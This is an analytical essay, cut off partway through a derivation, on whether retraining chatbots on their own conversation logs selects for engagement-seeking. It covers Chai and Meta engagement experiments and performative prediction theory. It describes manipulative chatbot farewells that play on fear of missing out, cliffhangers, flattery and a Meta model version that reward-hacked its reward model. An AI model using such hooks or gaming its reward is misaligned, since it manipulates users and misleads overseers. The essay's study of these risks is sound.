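# Can retraining on deployment conversations select for engagement-seeking model behavior?

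## How conversations become training data, and what counts as engagement-seeking

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many of the companies that make them train each new model partly on conversations that people had with earlier ones. These deployment conversations, or logs, differ from most other training text because an earlier model wrote one side of each. That model's habits affect what users write back and when they leave, and therefore the text that the next model learns from.

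Keeping people talking is one habit that retraining on deployment conversations could spread. A company can train for it on purpose by rewarding long conversations or return visits. It is harder to tell whether the habit can also arise unintentionally when a company keeps retraining on its own logs. That depends a good deal on how conversations are selected and processed before the next model is trained on them.

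### One round of retraining

Developers build a model in stages, which OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists as pre-training, post-training and further improvement after deployment. In pre-training, the model learns to predict general text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, mainly through two methods.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on a chosen set of example replies, making it more likely to produce similar ones. The basic method does not distinguish better examples from worse ones, so the result depends almost entirely on who or what chose them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, each reply gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. People cannot rate millions of replies by hand, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict how raters would judge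 a reply, and use its predictions as the score. A reward model can learn to favor anything that went along with good ratings, including features the raters never noticed they were rewarding.

A round of retraining has five steps: collect, select, label, train, release.

Google collects more than the text of conversations. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists interaction logs and performance metrics alongside prompts and replies, and says that Google keeps information about how often a person uses the Gemini apps until that person deletes the account. One large provider therefore has data on return visits, though this doesn't prove that anyone trains on it.

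During selection, companies discard much of the material. Meta says it removes duplicates and "low-quality content" from its datasets, but doesn't define low quality. Companies then label what is left. Meta's labels can cover sentiment, topic, safety, relevance or human ratings. Google has reviewers assess whether replies were low quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. A suggested reply could serve directly as an example for supervised fine-tuning, and a set of judgments could train a reward model. After training, companies release the new model and log its conversations for the next round. Meta adds people's interactions with its AI features to its training data on a rolling basis, so one round may not be clearly separate from the next.

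Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) ran a small version of this cycle in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, using a "self-feeding chatbot". They trained it on small talk between pairs of crowdworkers, then had other crowdworkers chat with it. A classifier estimated from each user message whether the user was satisfied. If the estimate passed 0.5, the message became a new example for the chatbot to imitate. If it fell short, the chatbot apologized and asked what it should have said, and the answer became a second kind of training data.

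The chatbot had to pick the right reply from 20 candidates. It picked correctly 44.7% of the time when trained only on 131,000 examples of human conversation. Adding 60,000 examples of each new kind raised that to 46.3%. Hancock and colleagues also tried having the chatbot imitate its own earlier replies instead of its users' messages, and accuracy fell to 39.0%. Keeping only the replies that seemed to satisfy users raised it to 40.4%, still well below the original 44.7%.

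That failed variant more closely resembles a modern assistant. In small talk both sides play the same part, so a chatbot can learn by copying its users. With an assistant, one side asks and the other answers, and Hancock and colleagues were unsure whether user messages would still help. A company that trains a model to directly imitate its assistant's logged replies is copying an earlier model's output.

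The experiment also gave a small sign that the deployed model affects the data used to retrain it. A chatbot retrained halfway through the collection of feedback ended up 0.4 points more accurate than one whose feedback all came from a single version, apparently because the later feedback addressed the newer version's mistakes. We can learn almost nothing about engagement from the study, since the conversations that supplied the feedback ran for a fixed ten turns with paid workers.

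### Which companies train on consumer chats

For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King and colleagues read the privacy policies of six US developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. As of late 2026, most large providers still reserve the right to do so, with Microsoft the main exception.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google trains generative models on Gemini chats while the Keep Activity setting is on. xAI may train on prompts to its chatbot, Grok, and on Grok's replies, but logged-in users can opt out (xAI, 2025). Meta's training data includes interactions with its AI features. According to a March 2026 clarification in Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), these can include messages people choose to share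 with those features.

In 2025, Anthropic changed its consent policy for training on consumer chats. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes this training as something users choose to allow. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, in which Anthropic may train models on chats unless the user disables the setting. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, turning the setting off later keeps chats out of future training but doesn't remove them from models already trained or training runs already under way.

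Microsoft says it does not use prompts, replies or feedback from its new consumer Copilot app, available since August 18, 2026, to train foundation models, the large general models the app is built on. For the older app, Microsoft still says it trains on conversations unless the user opts out, except those of minors and of users in several countries.

These policies bias the training data in two ways. First, they exclude most business data. OpenAI, for example, does not train on it by default. The remaining conversations are probably more often personal, and advice and company matter more in those than in office work. Second, rating a reply can make more of a user's conversations available for training. OpenAI may train on an entire conversation after a thumbs up or down, even if the user has opted out, and Google can use up to 24 hours of chats attached to a piece of feedback. Anthropic's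 *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company stores the whole conversation behind a rating and may train on it. People who rate replies may therefore have a disproportionate influence on the next model.

All this establishes what companies may do, but not what they actually do. How they select training data is the hardest step to see from outside. Jennifer King, the Stanford researcher who led the 2025 policy study, complained in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) of "very little transparency" about what companies remove from the data and how they clean it. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* scores xAI zero on disclosure of which usage data goes into its models.

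### What counts as engagement-seeking

Engagement is how much people use a system, measured by turns per conversation, time spent or return visits. High engagement isn't bad in itself, since people use good tools a lot. Engagement-seeking behavior is a pattern of replies that lengthens conversations or brings users back beyond what their purpose requires. "Seeking" describes what the replies tend to do and doesn't imply that the model has a motive.

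*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harmful social behavior in chatbots, uses a similar definition. Its design code forbids "engagement hooks", tactics that extend the conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency "beyond what users actually asked for". The benchmark has to judge single replies, whereas a training loop produces tendencies that may show up only across thousands of them. "Asked for" also differs slightly from "purpose" as a standard. If someone wants a flight to Portland, asking whether they mean Oregon or Maine serves their purpose even though they didn't ask for a question.

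That clarifying question adds a turn, but it is fine because the answer depends on which city the user names. If the answer were the same for every city, the question would only lengthen the conversation and would no longer be fine. Judging a feature therefore requires checking whether it makes conversations longer or return visits more frequent than the same reply without it, and whether the extra use serves what the user came for.

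A two-hour tutoring session on integration by parts is not engagement-seeking if the student needs two hours to learn the method. It would be engagement-seeking if the tutor kept producing exercises after the student had mastered the method and wanted to stop, even though the transcript might look much the same.

Closing offers of more help are harder to classify. After a recipe, an offer to write the shopping list may save the user some typing. The same kind of offer after every reply, even a currency conversion, looks more like an attempt to prolong the conversation. A single reply isn't enough to tell which it is, and neither is the rate at which users accept, since people accept plenty of things they don't need. It would help to know whether the extra turns benefited them.

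Cliffhangers are a clearer case of engagement-seeking. A reply that gives four of the five tips requested and hints that the fifth is the surprising one withholds part of the answer to get another message. The exception is when the user has asked for a serial story, which is meant to have suspense. Huang and colleagues allow for such cases by treating each of their requirements as a default that an informed adult may override, for instance by requesting role-play.

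Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user, is a separate property from engagement-seeking. Praise for a mediocre poem can leave the poet happy after one exchange, or it can bring the poet back every evening with a new poem, and only the second outcome is engagement. A model could also prolong conversations without sycophancy, by picking arguments. Huang and colleagues list flattery and deference under a different principle from engagement hooks. Evidence of sycophancy, such as the 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model sycophantic, does not by itself establish engagement-seeking.

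Wordiness also differs from engagement-seeking, since it concerns the length of a reply rather than how much the user keeps using the model afterward. A long reply can finish the job in one turn, though it may take more time to read. A very short reply can keep the user coming back if it leaves out what they needed. Measuring engagement in turns may therefore give a different result from measuring it in minutes, even for the same model.

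The definition is hard to apply when conversation is the purpose. Someone who opens a chatbot for company has no task to finish, so deciding what goes "beyond what their purpose requires" depends on a judgment about what is good for that person, which can't be made from logs alone.

### Four kinds of training

Training favors engagement most openly when it uses an engagement objective, a target that explicitly rewards conversation length, time spent or return visits. Companies could have a commercial reason to adopt one. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) notes that Meta, Google and OpenAI are all exploring advertising for their chatbots, which would create an incentive to increase engagement. xAI already gives "more accurate, relevant, and engaging responses" as an aim of training on user data, and Meta wants its AI features to be "helpful, engaging and responsible".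 But these phrases describe qualities of a product, and neither company's page mentions a reward for longer conversations.

Training on user reactions is less direct. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gave the example of models learning from aggregated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This training favors engagement only to the extent that the replies people like also keep them talking or bring them back.

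Filtering logs can also impose an implicit reward, a preference that nobody wrote down as one. Suppose an engineer drops every conversation in which the user sent fewer than three messages, because many of these are typos and tests. The filter also removes replies that answered the question completely, after which the user left, and it keeps replies that drew out two more messages. The training set then favors engagement even though the engineer wasn't selecting for it.

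By comparison, plain imitation of all logs may be close to neutral. But a conversation with thirty replies can supply thirty times as many training examples as a conversation with one reply, so the number of examples each conversation contributes still needs checking.

A company can combine these methods when training a model, which makes it hard to tell from the finished model which one produced a given behavior.

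### The argument in four premises

With an engagement objective, a drift toward engagement-seeking would surprise nobody. The case for expecting one without such an objective rests on four premises.

1. Model behavior changes how long people talk.
2. Some step in training favors replies that precede longer conversations.
3. The effect compounds over rounds.
4. No opposing force cancels it.

Even when all four conditions hold, the result is only longer conversations or more of them. A model that became steadily more useful might meet all four, and people would be right to use it more. The model's behavior counts as engagement-seeking only if the added use also goes beyond what users' purposes require, and showing that takes evidence about what the extra turns contained.

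The first premise is a causal claim, and logs are weak evidence for it because long conversations may come from hard problems or talkative users, whatever the model does. The strongest evidence would come from A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a system and compare the outcomes.

The second premise requires only that a reply come before the later turns, because a training rule that favors long conversations credits earlier replies whether or not they caused the later turns. But if those replies had no influence on length, the credit would fall more or less at random and would not teach the model to prolong conversations. The first two premises therefore both have to hold, and for the same sorts of replies.

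A slight preference would become a large change by compounding over repeated rounds of retraining. Suppose a model ends 10% of its replies with a needless hook, and each round raises the odds of a hook by a tenth. In this invented example, the share of replies ending with a hook rises to about 11% after one round, 22% after ten and 66% after thirty. The effect compounds only if each round starts from the behavior the last one produced. If a company trains each new model from scratch, and mixes a few conversation logs into a large body of data that no deployed model influenced, the same small shift might recur each time without accumulating.

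Many possible opposing forces bear on the fourth premise. Irritated users leave or press thumbs down. Developers can write rules against hooks and train models to follow them. Human reviewers can mark bad replies, but how much this would help depends on what they look for. Google's reviewers check for replies that are low quality, inaccurate or harmful. If a cliffhanger is accurate and does no obvious harm, whether they would mark it depends on whether their instructions count it as low quality.

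## Whether a model's behavior changes how long people keep talking

The largest published A/B tests of whether a model's behavior changes how long people keep talking come from companies that were trying to increase engagement. These tests can show that a model's replies can lengthen conversations under conditions chosen to produce that effect.

### Choosing among replies at Chai

Chai is an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai's developers got people to talk for longer. The chatbot ran on GPT-J, a model far weaker than any current one, so the study is dated in that respect. It is still useful because most of its tests used the same chatbot and changed only which of its replies people saw.

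The method starts with labels that users produce without meaning to. One label marks a reply as engaging (1) if the user sent at least K more messages after it, and 0 otherwise, where the developers choose K. In a conversation with ten chatbot replies and K set to 2, the first eight get a 1 and the last two get a 0. Another label is 0 if the user pressed the app's retry button to get a different version of the reply, and 1 otherwise. Irvine and colleagues also tried star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

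They then trained a small reward model to predict a label from the reply and the recent conversation. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot drafted several replies, usually four, and the app sent only the one the reward model scored highest. They did not use the reward model to retrain the chatbot. In A/B tests, some users got this filter and others got the same chatbot without it. Apart from any delay from the extra drafting, the two groups differed only in which drafts they received.

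With 12 million labeled replies, filtering for continuation increased the number of user messages per conversation by 50.9%. Irvine and colleagues report a largest gain of 70%. To measure retention, they followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days and checked how many were still using the app. The percentages below are relative to a group with no filter.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Retention at day 30 |
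|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues write that the 70% gain in conversation length "translates to" a gain of more than 30% in retention, but the two figures come from different tests. In the group with 30.3% better retention, conversations were only 16.8% longer. The filter that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. A company could raise either conversation length or retention without much effect on the other.

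The paper is rough in places (it gives one margin of error as "±X%"), and its effect sizes vary from test to test. Filtering on retries lengthened conversations by 3.6% over the thirty days but by 20.6% in a separate test with 12 million labels. Because the filter lengthened conversations in test after test, the direction of the effect is much more certain than any single estimate of its size.

Models can also differ in how long users keep talking to them without a filter. Irvine and colleagues tested Pygmalion, a version of GPT-J that other developers had fine-tuned differently. Without the filter, its conversations ran 16.4% longer than those of Chai's own version. Adding the filter raised the gain to 54.3%, so the two effects were roughly additive.

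Conversation length depends on how quickly a model replies as well as on its wording. When Irvine and colleagues added one second of artificial delay, conversations became 3.0% shorter, and two seconds made them 6.1% shorter. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found a similar effect on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare chatbots. The study looked at days when a provider's servers were congested, which slows answers for reasons unrelated to what a particular visitor asked. Each one-unit increase in the slowness of the first answer, on a logarithmic scale, reduced the chance of a second question by about 2 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise. Using conversation length to judge the content of replies therefore partly measures server speed.

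### Fifteen versions of Meta's AI characters

Irvine and colleagues hoped to build a "data fly-wheel" next, retraining the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations. Meta has since run something similar. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. The stated goal was to increase engagement.

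Each round begins with conversations that the public and paid testers had with the version just released. Meta filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates, and balances the rest, for instance by capping any one character at 3% of the sample. Annotators then compare alternative replies and pick the more engaging one, and their choices are used to train a reward model. A model writes several replies to each sampled conversation, and the highest-scoring reply becomes an example for supervised fine-tuning if its score clears a threshold. Reinforcement learning follows, using the same reward model. Each round of training starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 model, so behavior apparently passes from one version to the next mainly through the data.

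Users' own behavior plays a smaller part. Meta trained separate models to predict whether the user would write again within ten minutes of a reply and whether the user would give it a thumbs up. It used both predictions to help rank candidate replies for fine-tuning. Ranking on the first prediction comes close to length weighting (giving a reply more influence on training because the conversation after it was longer), but the prediction covers only the user's next message.

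Nie and colleagues kept these predictors out of reinforcement learning because a model could too easily learn to exploit them. People tended to give a thumbs up near the end of a conversation, where thanks and pleasantries are common, so the predictor learned to give flattery higher scores. It also scored wordy replies above clarifying questions.

Each new version then goes into a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of users in each group. Meta reports two measures:

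- Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user engages. Someone active on three of the seven days contributes 3/7, and someone who never shows up contributes 0.
- Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement over the week, such as messages sent, among users who engaged at all.

The lift is the percentage by which the new version's group exceeds the control group. The table gives the lifts after launch, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

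| Version | Release | Breadth lift (%) | Depth lift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Aug 2024 | −0.4 (−1.7 to 1.0) | 3.5 (−0.8 to 8.0) |
| 9 | Sep 2024 | 1.7 (0.7 to 2.8) | 1.4 (−3.0 to 6.0) |
| 10 | Sep 2024 | 2.1 (0.9 to 3.3) | 3.8 (0.4 to 7.3) |
| 11 | Oct 2024 | 4.5 (3.5 to 5.5) | 18.2 (15.8 to 20.7) |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | 0.1 (−0.4 to 0.5) | −2.9 (−5.6 to −0.2) |
| 13 | Jan 2025 | 2.1 (1.6 to 2.7) | 19.4 (17.2 to 21.7) |
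| 14 | Feb 2025 | 8.8 (6.5 to 11.2) | 11.2 (7.4 to 15.2) |
| 15 | Mar 2025 | 0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) | 5.0 (4.0 to 6.0) |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions raised both measures. Their figures show six, because version 8 scored slightly below its baseline on breadth, and only four of those six have intervals that exclude zero on both measures. This is still strong evidence, since gains of 18% and 19% in depth are far outside the margin of error.

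Depth leaves out everyone who didn't engage, so a version that drove away light users would raise the average among those who stayed, even if nobody wrote more. That probably doesn't explain the large increases, because it would take the loss of a great many light users, and breadth rose in the same tests.

A more serious problem for the first premise is that a new version can include new features as well as new conversational habits. Version 9 let users ask for images, which is a product improvement rather than a change in how the model behaves. In Meta's test of that feature against text-only chat, breadth rose 1.7%, the same as the gain for the whole version. Version 10 let the model send pictures without being asked, which is at least a behavior of the model. Nie and colleagues call this the main driver of version 10's gain, though they made other changes at the same time.

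A comparison by Meta avoids this problem. Meta ran reinforcement learning on the same model twice, once with conversations from the latest version and once with conversations from older versions. Training on the latest conversations produced 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more engagement breadth than training on the older ones. More recent conversations therefore made the same engagement training more effective, which is relevant to arguments about repeated retraining.

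#### The failed round and the side effects

Depth fell in the A/B test of version 12. Before release, Meta checks how often a reward model scores the new version's replies higher than the old version's. For version 12, the figure was unusually high on conversations from the public, at 70.7%, but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers. The model had apparently learned to raise its scores from the reward model in ways that did not please users. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward in a way that doesn't serve the reward's purpose.

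Meta afterward set a ceiling of 65% on this preference rate. Nie and colleagues say that later versions stayed under it, but they report a rate of 68.1% on public conversations for version 14, which had the largest breadth gain. A high rate alone therefore doesn't seem to distinguish a failed version from a successful one. The gap between the public and internal rates may be a better warning sign, since it was much wider for version 12 than for version 14.

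Other side effects were mixed. Violations of the model's character instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Its score on a test of basic programming problems dropped from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14, while its score on a math test rose slightly. Replies also became shorter over those versions, from an average of 68 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 41, so longer replies don't explain what kept people on the app.

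Two of the side effects could occur in a company with no interest in engagement. Meta wanted to train on difficult conversations and at first picked those whose replies scored lowest. But long conversations generally scored lower, so this made role-play and romantic conversations four times as common as they should have been. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier replies in the conversations it trained on. A habit in the logs can therefore grow without being rewarded, though nobody has shown that emojis keep people talking.

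Neither company tested whether the extra conversation benefited users. The drop in retries at Chai suggests that people liked the replies better, and Meta's model followed instructions more faithfully, so some of the added use may have come from better replies. The experiments show that engagement increased, but they don't establish whether the models' behavior was engagement-seeking.

### A hook at the moment of leaving

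Chai and Meta tested several behaviors together, so their results don't show which ones were responsible. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports a narrower experiment on what a companion chatbot writes when the user is about to leave. The experiment compared five kinds of manipulative farewell with a control and measured engagement after the chatbot's last message.

One kind of message used fear of missing out, making users wonder what they would miss if they left. Every participant in that group responded with curiosity, often with replies such as "Sure what is it?", and only 4.1% reacted negatively. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of these messages' effect on all three measures of engagement, but enjoyment did not. People therefore don't seem to have stayed because they were enjoying themselves. Anger also kept some people replying, though not for longer, perhaps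 because they only wanted to correct the chatbot.

This experiment comes closest to testing the cliffhanger directly, and it is the best evidence here that a specific engagement-seeking habit prolongs conversations. The effect is more certain than the curiosity explanation, because the experiment varied the messages, not people's curiosity. Manipulative farewells also don't all work the same way. When messages presented the chatbot as emotionally neglected, curiosity appeared to be linked to less engagement, and the study suggests that neediness may have put people off.

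### Habits that accompany long conversations

Most claims about chatbots and long conversations are based on logs rather than experiments. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot presented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer.

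The logs contain 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Where the model is known, most conversations were with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A language model labeled each message for 28 features, including romantic interest, flattery and claims of sentience. Moore and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found moderate agreement with its labels overall, and much better agreement on the chatbot's romantic messages.

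For each feature, they fitted this equation across messages:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (feature present) + c × (fraction of the conversation completed)

The number b measures the difference in the logarithm of the remaining length when the feature is present, so e to the power b is the ratio of the remaining length with the feature to the remaining length without it. For romantic interest, that ratio is above 2. The equation controls only for the fraction completed, not for who the user was, what the conversation was about or which model wrote the replies.

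Even that one control, for how far through a conversation a message comes, doesn't account for the conversation's total length. Suppose a romantic message comes halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages, and an ordinary one comes halfway through a conversation of 500. The romantic message has twice as many messages after it, but only because its conversation is twice as long. The ratio therefore shows that romantic messages turn up in long conversations. It would look much the same if people became romantic only after hours of talking, or if people who wanted a romance had planned to talk for longer from the start.

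A few heavy users could also drive the result, because two of the 19 participants account for 48% of all messages. Moore and colleagues widened their margins of error to allow for similarity among messages from the same person, but this doesn't change the estimate itself. Users also often expressed romantic interest first, and the chatbot was then much more likely to do so within the next three messages.

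Moore and colleagues mostly describe these findings as correlations and call for causal research, though they write in their conclusion that relationship themes "promoted" very long conversations. They also say the sample isn't representative. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, some had already appeared in the press, and the researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusions. The pattern could be real in this group but absent from ordinary use, such as asking for recipes or homework help.

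Asking questions is a more ordinary behavior that might keep people talking, since questions invite an answer. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) studied questions in four public collections of conversations, three with real chatbots and one with people writing the assistant's part. They separated curiosity-oriented questions, such as "What assumptions are you making?", from questions that clarify a task or keep the conversation moving, such as "Would you like me to continue?" Between 17% and 28% of the questions were curiosity-oriented.

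The researchers paired each curious question with another question from the same model family on a similar topic and compared what users wrote next. After curious questions, users' messages were about 11 words longer in one collection, 6 in another and 3 in a third, with no increase in the fourth. In the three chatbot collections, a language model also rated these messages as showing more curiosity. The effect didn't clearly last. A smaller analysis of five successive user messages found slightly less curiosity than in the comparison group for the first three, and slightly more only by the fifth.

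Borah and colleagues measured the content of the user's next message, which doesn't exist if the user leaves, so their result isn't evidence that questions prolong conversations. They also compared one kind of question with another, never with a plain answer. The comparison group included the routine offer to continue, which is the more obvious way to extend a conversation.

In a separate study comparing questions with answers, 50 people judged 230 sets of responses. Participants most often preferred the direct answer, but they more often picked the curious question as the one that would make them want to keep thinking or asking. The response that makes people want to continue can therefore differ from the one that satisfies them. Similarly, at Chai, the labels that were best for conversation length differed from those that were best for retention.

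Past conversations with a user can also change the model's behavior, which makes logs even harder to interpret. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 386 conversations between 110 people and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. Participants talked to the chatbot weekly for four weeks, and it had memory of earlier sessions. A language model labeled each user message by the kind of vulnerability it expressed, if any, and each reply by its type. Chu and colleagues used these labels to estimate how likely each type of reply was to follow each type of message in each week.

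The probability of a follow-up question fell by about 8 percentage points a week when users described inner distress, or roughly 25 points between the first week and the fourth, and by 6.5 points a week when the distress had an outside cause. Replies that set boundaries or referred the user elsewhere became more common for inner distress. The mix of user messages stayed about the same, and the decline also appeared when a different language model did the labeling.

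Nobody retrained GPT-4.1 between sessions, so this isn't evidence about a training loop. Participants also came back because the study asked them to, so their return visits don't show whether follow-up questions bring people back. In the audit, long-standing users got fewer questions. An analyst who saw only the logs might conclude that asking fewer questions made users stay, when the questions actually decreased after users had stayed.

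### Why an engagement objective is a special case

Changing a model's replies can change how long people talk and whether they return, but the evidence for particular behaviors is much thinner. Experiments support an effect for farewells that play on fear of missing out, for faster answers and, less clearly, for pictures the model sends unprompted. Romantic talk and claims of sentience have only been found to correlate with long conversations. Curious questions correlate with longer user messages, which don't necessarily mean longer conversations. No experiment covered here tests the effect of closing offers of more help, perhaps the most familiar example.

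These results show that developers can make a model keep people talking longer by deliberately selecting for engagement, but not that engagement-seeking would develop by accident. Chai's developers labeled replies that kept people talking as good, so their reward model favored those replies. Meta asked annotators which reply was more engaging, used predictions of whether users would write again, and judged each version by its engagement.

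Chai's result shows that some of the replies its chatbot would have written anyway kept people talking longer, and that a small model could learn from logs to pick them out. Any other training step that favored the same replies could have a similar effect, even if it had a different purpose.

Of these experiments, Chai's retry filter comes closest to selecting for engagement by accident. Its label didn't include conversation length or return visits, but the filter raised retention by 24.7%, twice as much as the filter built to keep conversations going. People press retry when they dislike a reply, though, so the simplest explanation is that users came back because the filter had made the chatbot better.

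## Performative prediction: where repeated retraining settles

Chai and Meta tested how changes to a model affected engagement over days or weeks. A company that keeps retraining on its own logs also feeds the results of each change into the next version. A small shift toward engagement-seeking could then fade, level off or keep growing. The third premise, that the effect compounds over rounds, depends on which happens. Performative prediction, a branch of machine learning theory, gives conditions for each outcome.

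The theory covers models whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's next dataset then appears to confirm the prediction. Feedback can also make a prediction wrong, as when a traffic service predicts a clear road and drivers switch to it and fill it up.

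### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard framework. Let θ be a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that a company collects while that model is in use. The function D is called the distribution map. For a chatbot, D(θ) would describe the conversations and ratings that users produce with model θ. The company doesn't know the whole map, because it sees data only from models it has released.

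A loss function measures a model's error on a piece of data. Repeated risk minimization is an idealized form of retraining:

next model = the model with the lowest average loss on data from D(current model)

The company collects data under the current model, finds the model that fits that data best, releases it and starts again.

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that other model would produce. The company can check for stability by comparing models on one set of data, but to check for optimality it would have to know how the data would change under models it has never released.

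Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

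Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. When X is +1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, although heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its predictions make the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call these two ways of reducing error "learning" and "steering". "Optimal" therefore refers only to the loss, which a company can lower partly by making people more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model gives no reason to change it, even if a better model exists. If a chatbot became stable while using many cliffhangers, retraining on its logs would preserve them.

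### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated risk minimization leads to a single stable model, whatever the starting point, when three conditions hold and the model's influence on the data is weak enough.

- Similar models produce similar data. If two models are some distance apart, their data distributions differ by at most ε times that distance. The measure for the data is the earth mover's distance, roughly the least work it takes to reshape one distribution into the other. A small ε means that the model has little influence.
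- The loss is smooth. Its gradient, the slope that training follows downhill, changes by at most β times any change in the data or the model.
- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl with at least a minimum curvature, γ. A bowl has one lowest point, and the more steeply it curves, the less that point moves when the data shift.

The influence is weak enough if εβ/γ is below 1. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance by a factor of at least 1,000. If it is 0.95, ten rounds are guaranteed to cut it by only about 40%.

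The proof compares two different starting models after one round of retraining. Their data differ by at most ε times the distance between the models, so the gradients of the two losses differ by at most εβ times that distance. The retrained models, which minimize these losses, are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the starting models. When εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings the models closer together, so repeated retraining converges to the same model from every starting point.

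Dropping any one of the conditions can break the result. Suppose the outcome is always 0 when the model predicts 1/2 or more, and always 1 when it predicts less. A company that predicts 1 collects zeros, so it retrains to predict 0, then collects ones and goes back to predicting 1. It cycles forever because no stable model exists.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal models are close together when the model's influence on the data, ε, is weak. If the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most L times any change in the data, the distance between a stable and an optimal model is at most 2Lε/γ. When influence is weak, retraining therefore finds a nearly optimal model even if no one is aiming for one. This is useful to a company that wants accurate predictions, but a low prediction error doesn't imply that users are better off.

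The assumption that a model's influence is weak and gradual is doubtful for a popular chatbot. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls such restrictions "patently false in practice". One reason is that people and systems often act on cutoffs. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin public schools, where students got extra help if their predicted chance of graduating fell below a threshold, so their actual chances jumped at that point. The output of Chai's filter could also change abruptly. The app sent only the highest-scoring draft, so a tiny change in scores could replace one reply with a completely different one.

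Stronger influence also makes stable models harder to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proved that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient solution. This is a worst-case result, and a stable model can still be easy to find in a loop with a simpler structure.

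A company can get around the problem by choosing at random among several models instead of using one. Farina and Perdomo proved that, if the loss is convex, common learning algorithms lead to a stable mixture however strongly or abruptly people respond. In the cycling example, a company could get as close to stability as it liked by switching at random between a model just above 1/2 and one just below it. But high precision may take a great many releases. Farina and Perdomo show in their paper on deployments that, in the worst case, the number of releases grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which is in the billions for large language models.

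### Weak signals and strong influence

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, found a way to analyze strong influence by assuming more about how a model affects its data. Hardt's main example is a platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. The platform gives videos with high predictions a more prominent place, and people watch them for longer as a result. Suppose that the average watch time for a video is

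average outcome = a × stable signal + b × current prediction

The stable signal is the part of the recorded outcome that does not depend on which model the platform uses. Hardt suggests it might represent the video's quality. The number a is the strength of the signal, and b is the influence of the model.

The platform trains its next model to minimize the squared error plus a penalty of d times the square of the prediction. This penalty is a form of regularization, and it discourages large predictions. For any one video, let m be the average outcome and p the new prediction. The average squared error is (p − m)² plus the variance of the outcome, which p cannot change. The platform therefore needs the p that minimizes

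(p − m)² + d × p²

The slope of this expression is 2(p − m) + 2dp, which equals zero at p = m/(1 + d). Replacing m with the formula for the average outcome gives Hardt's update rule:
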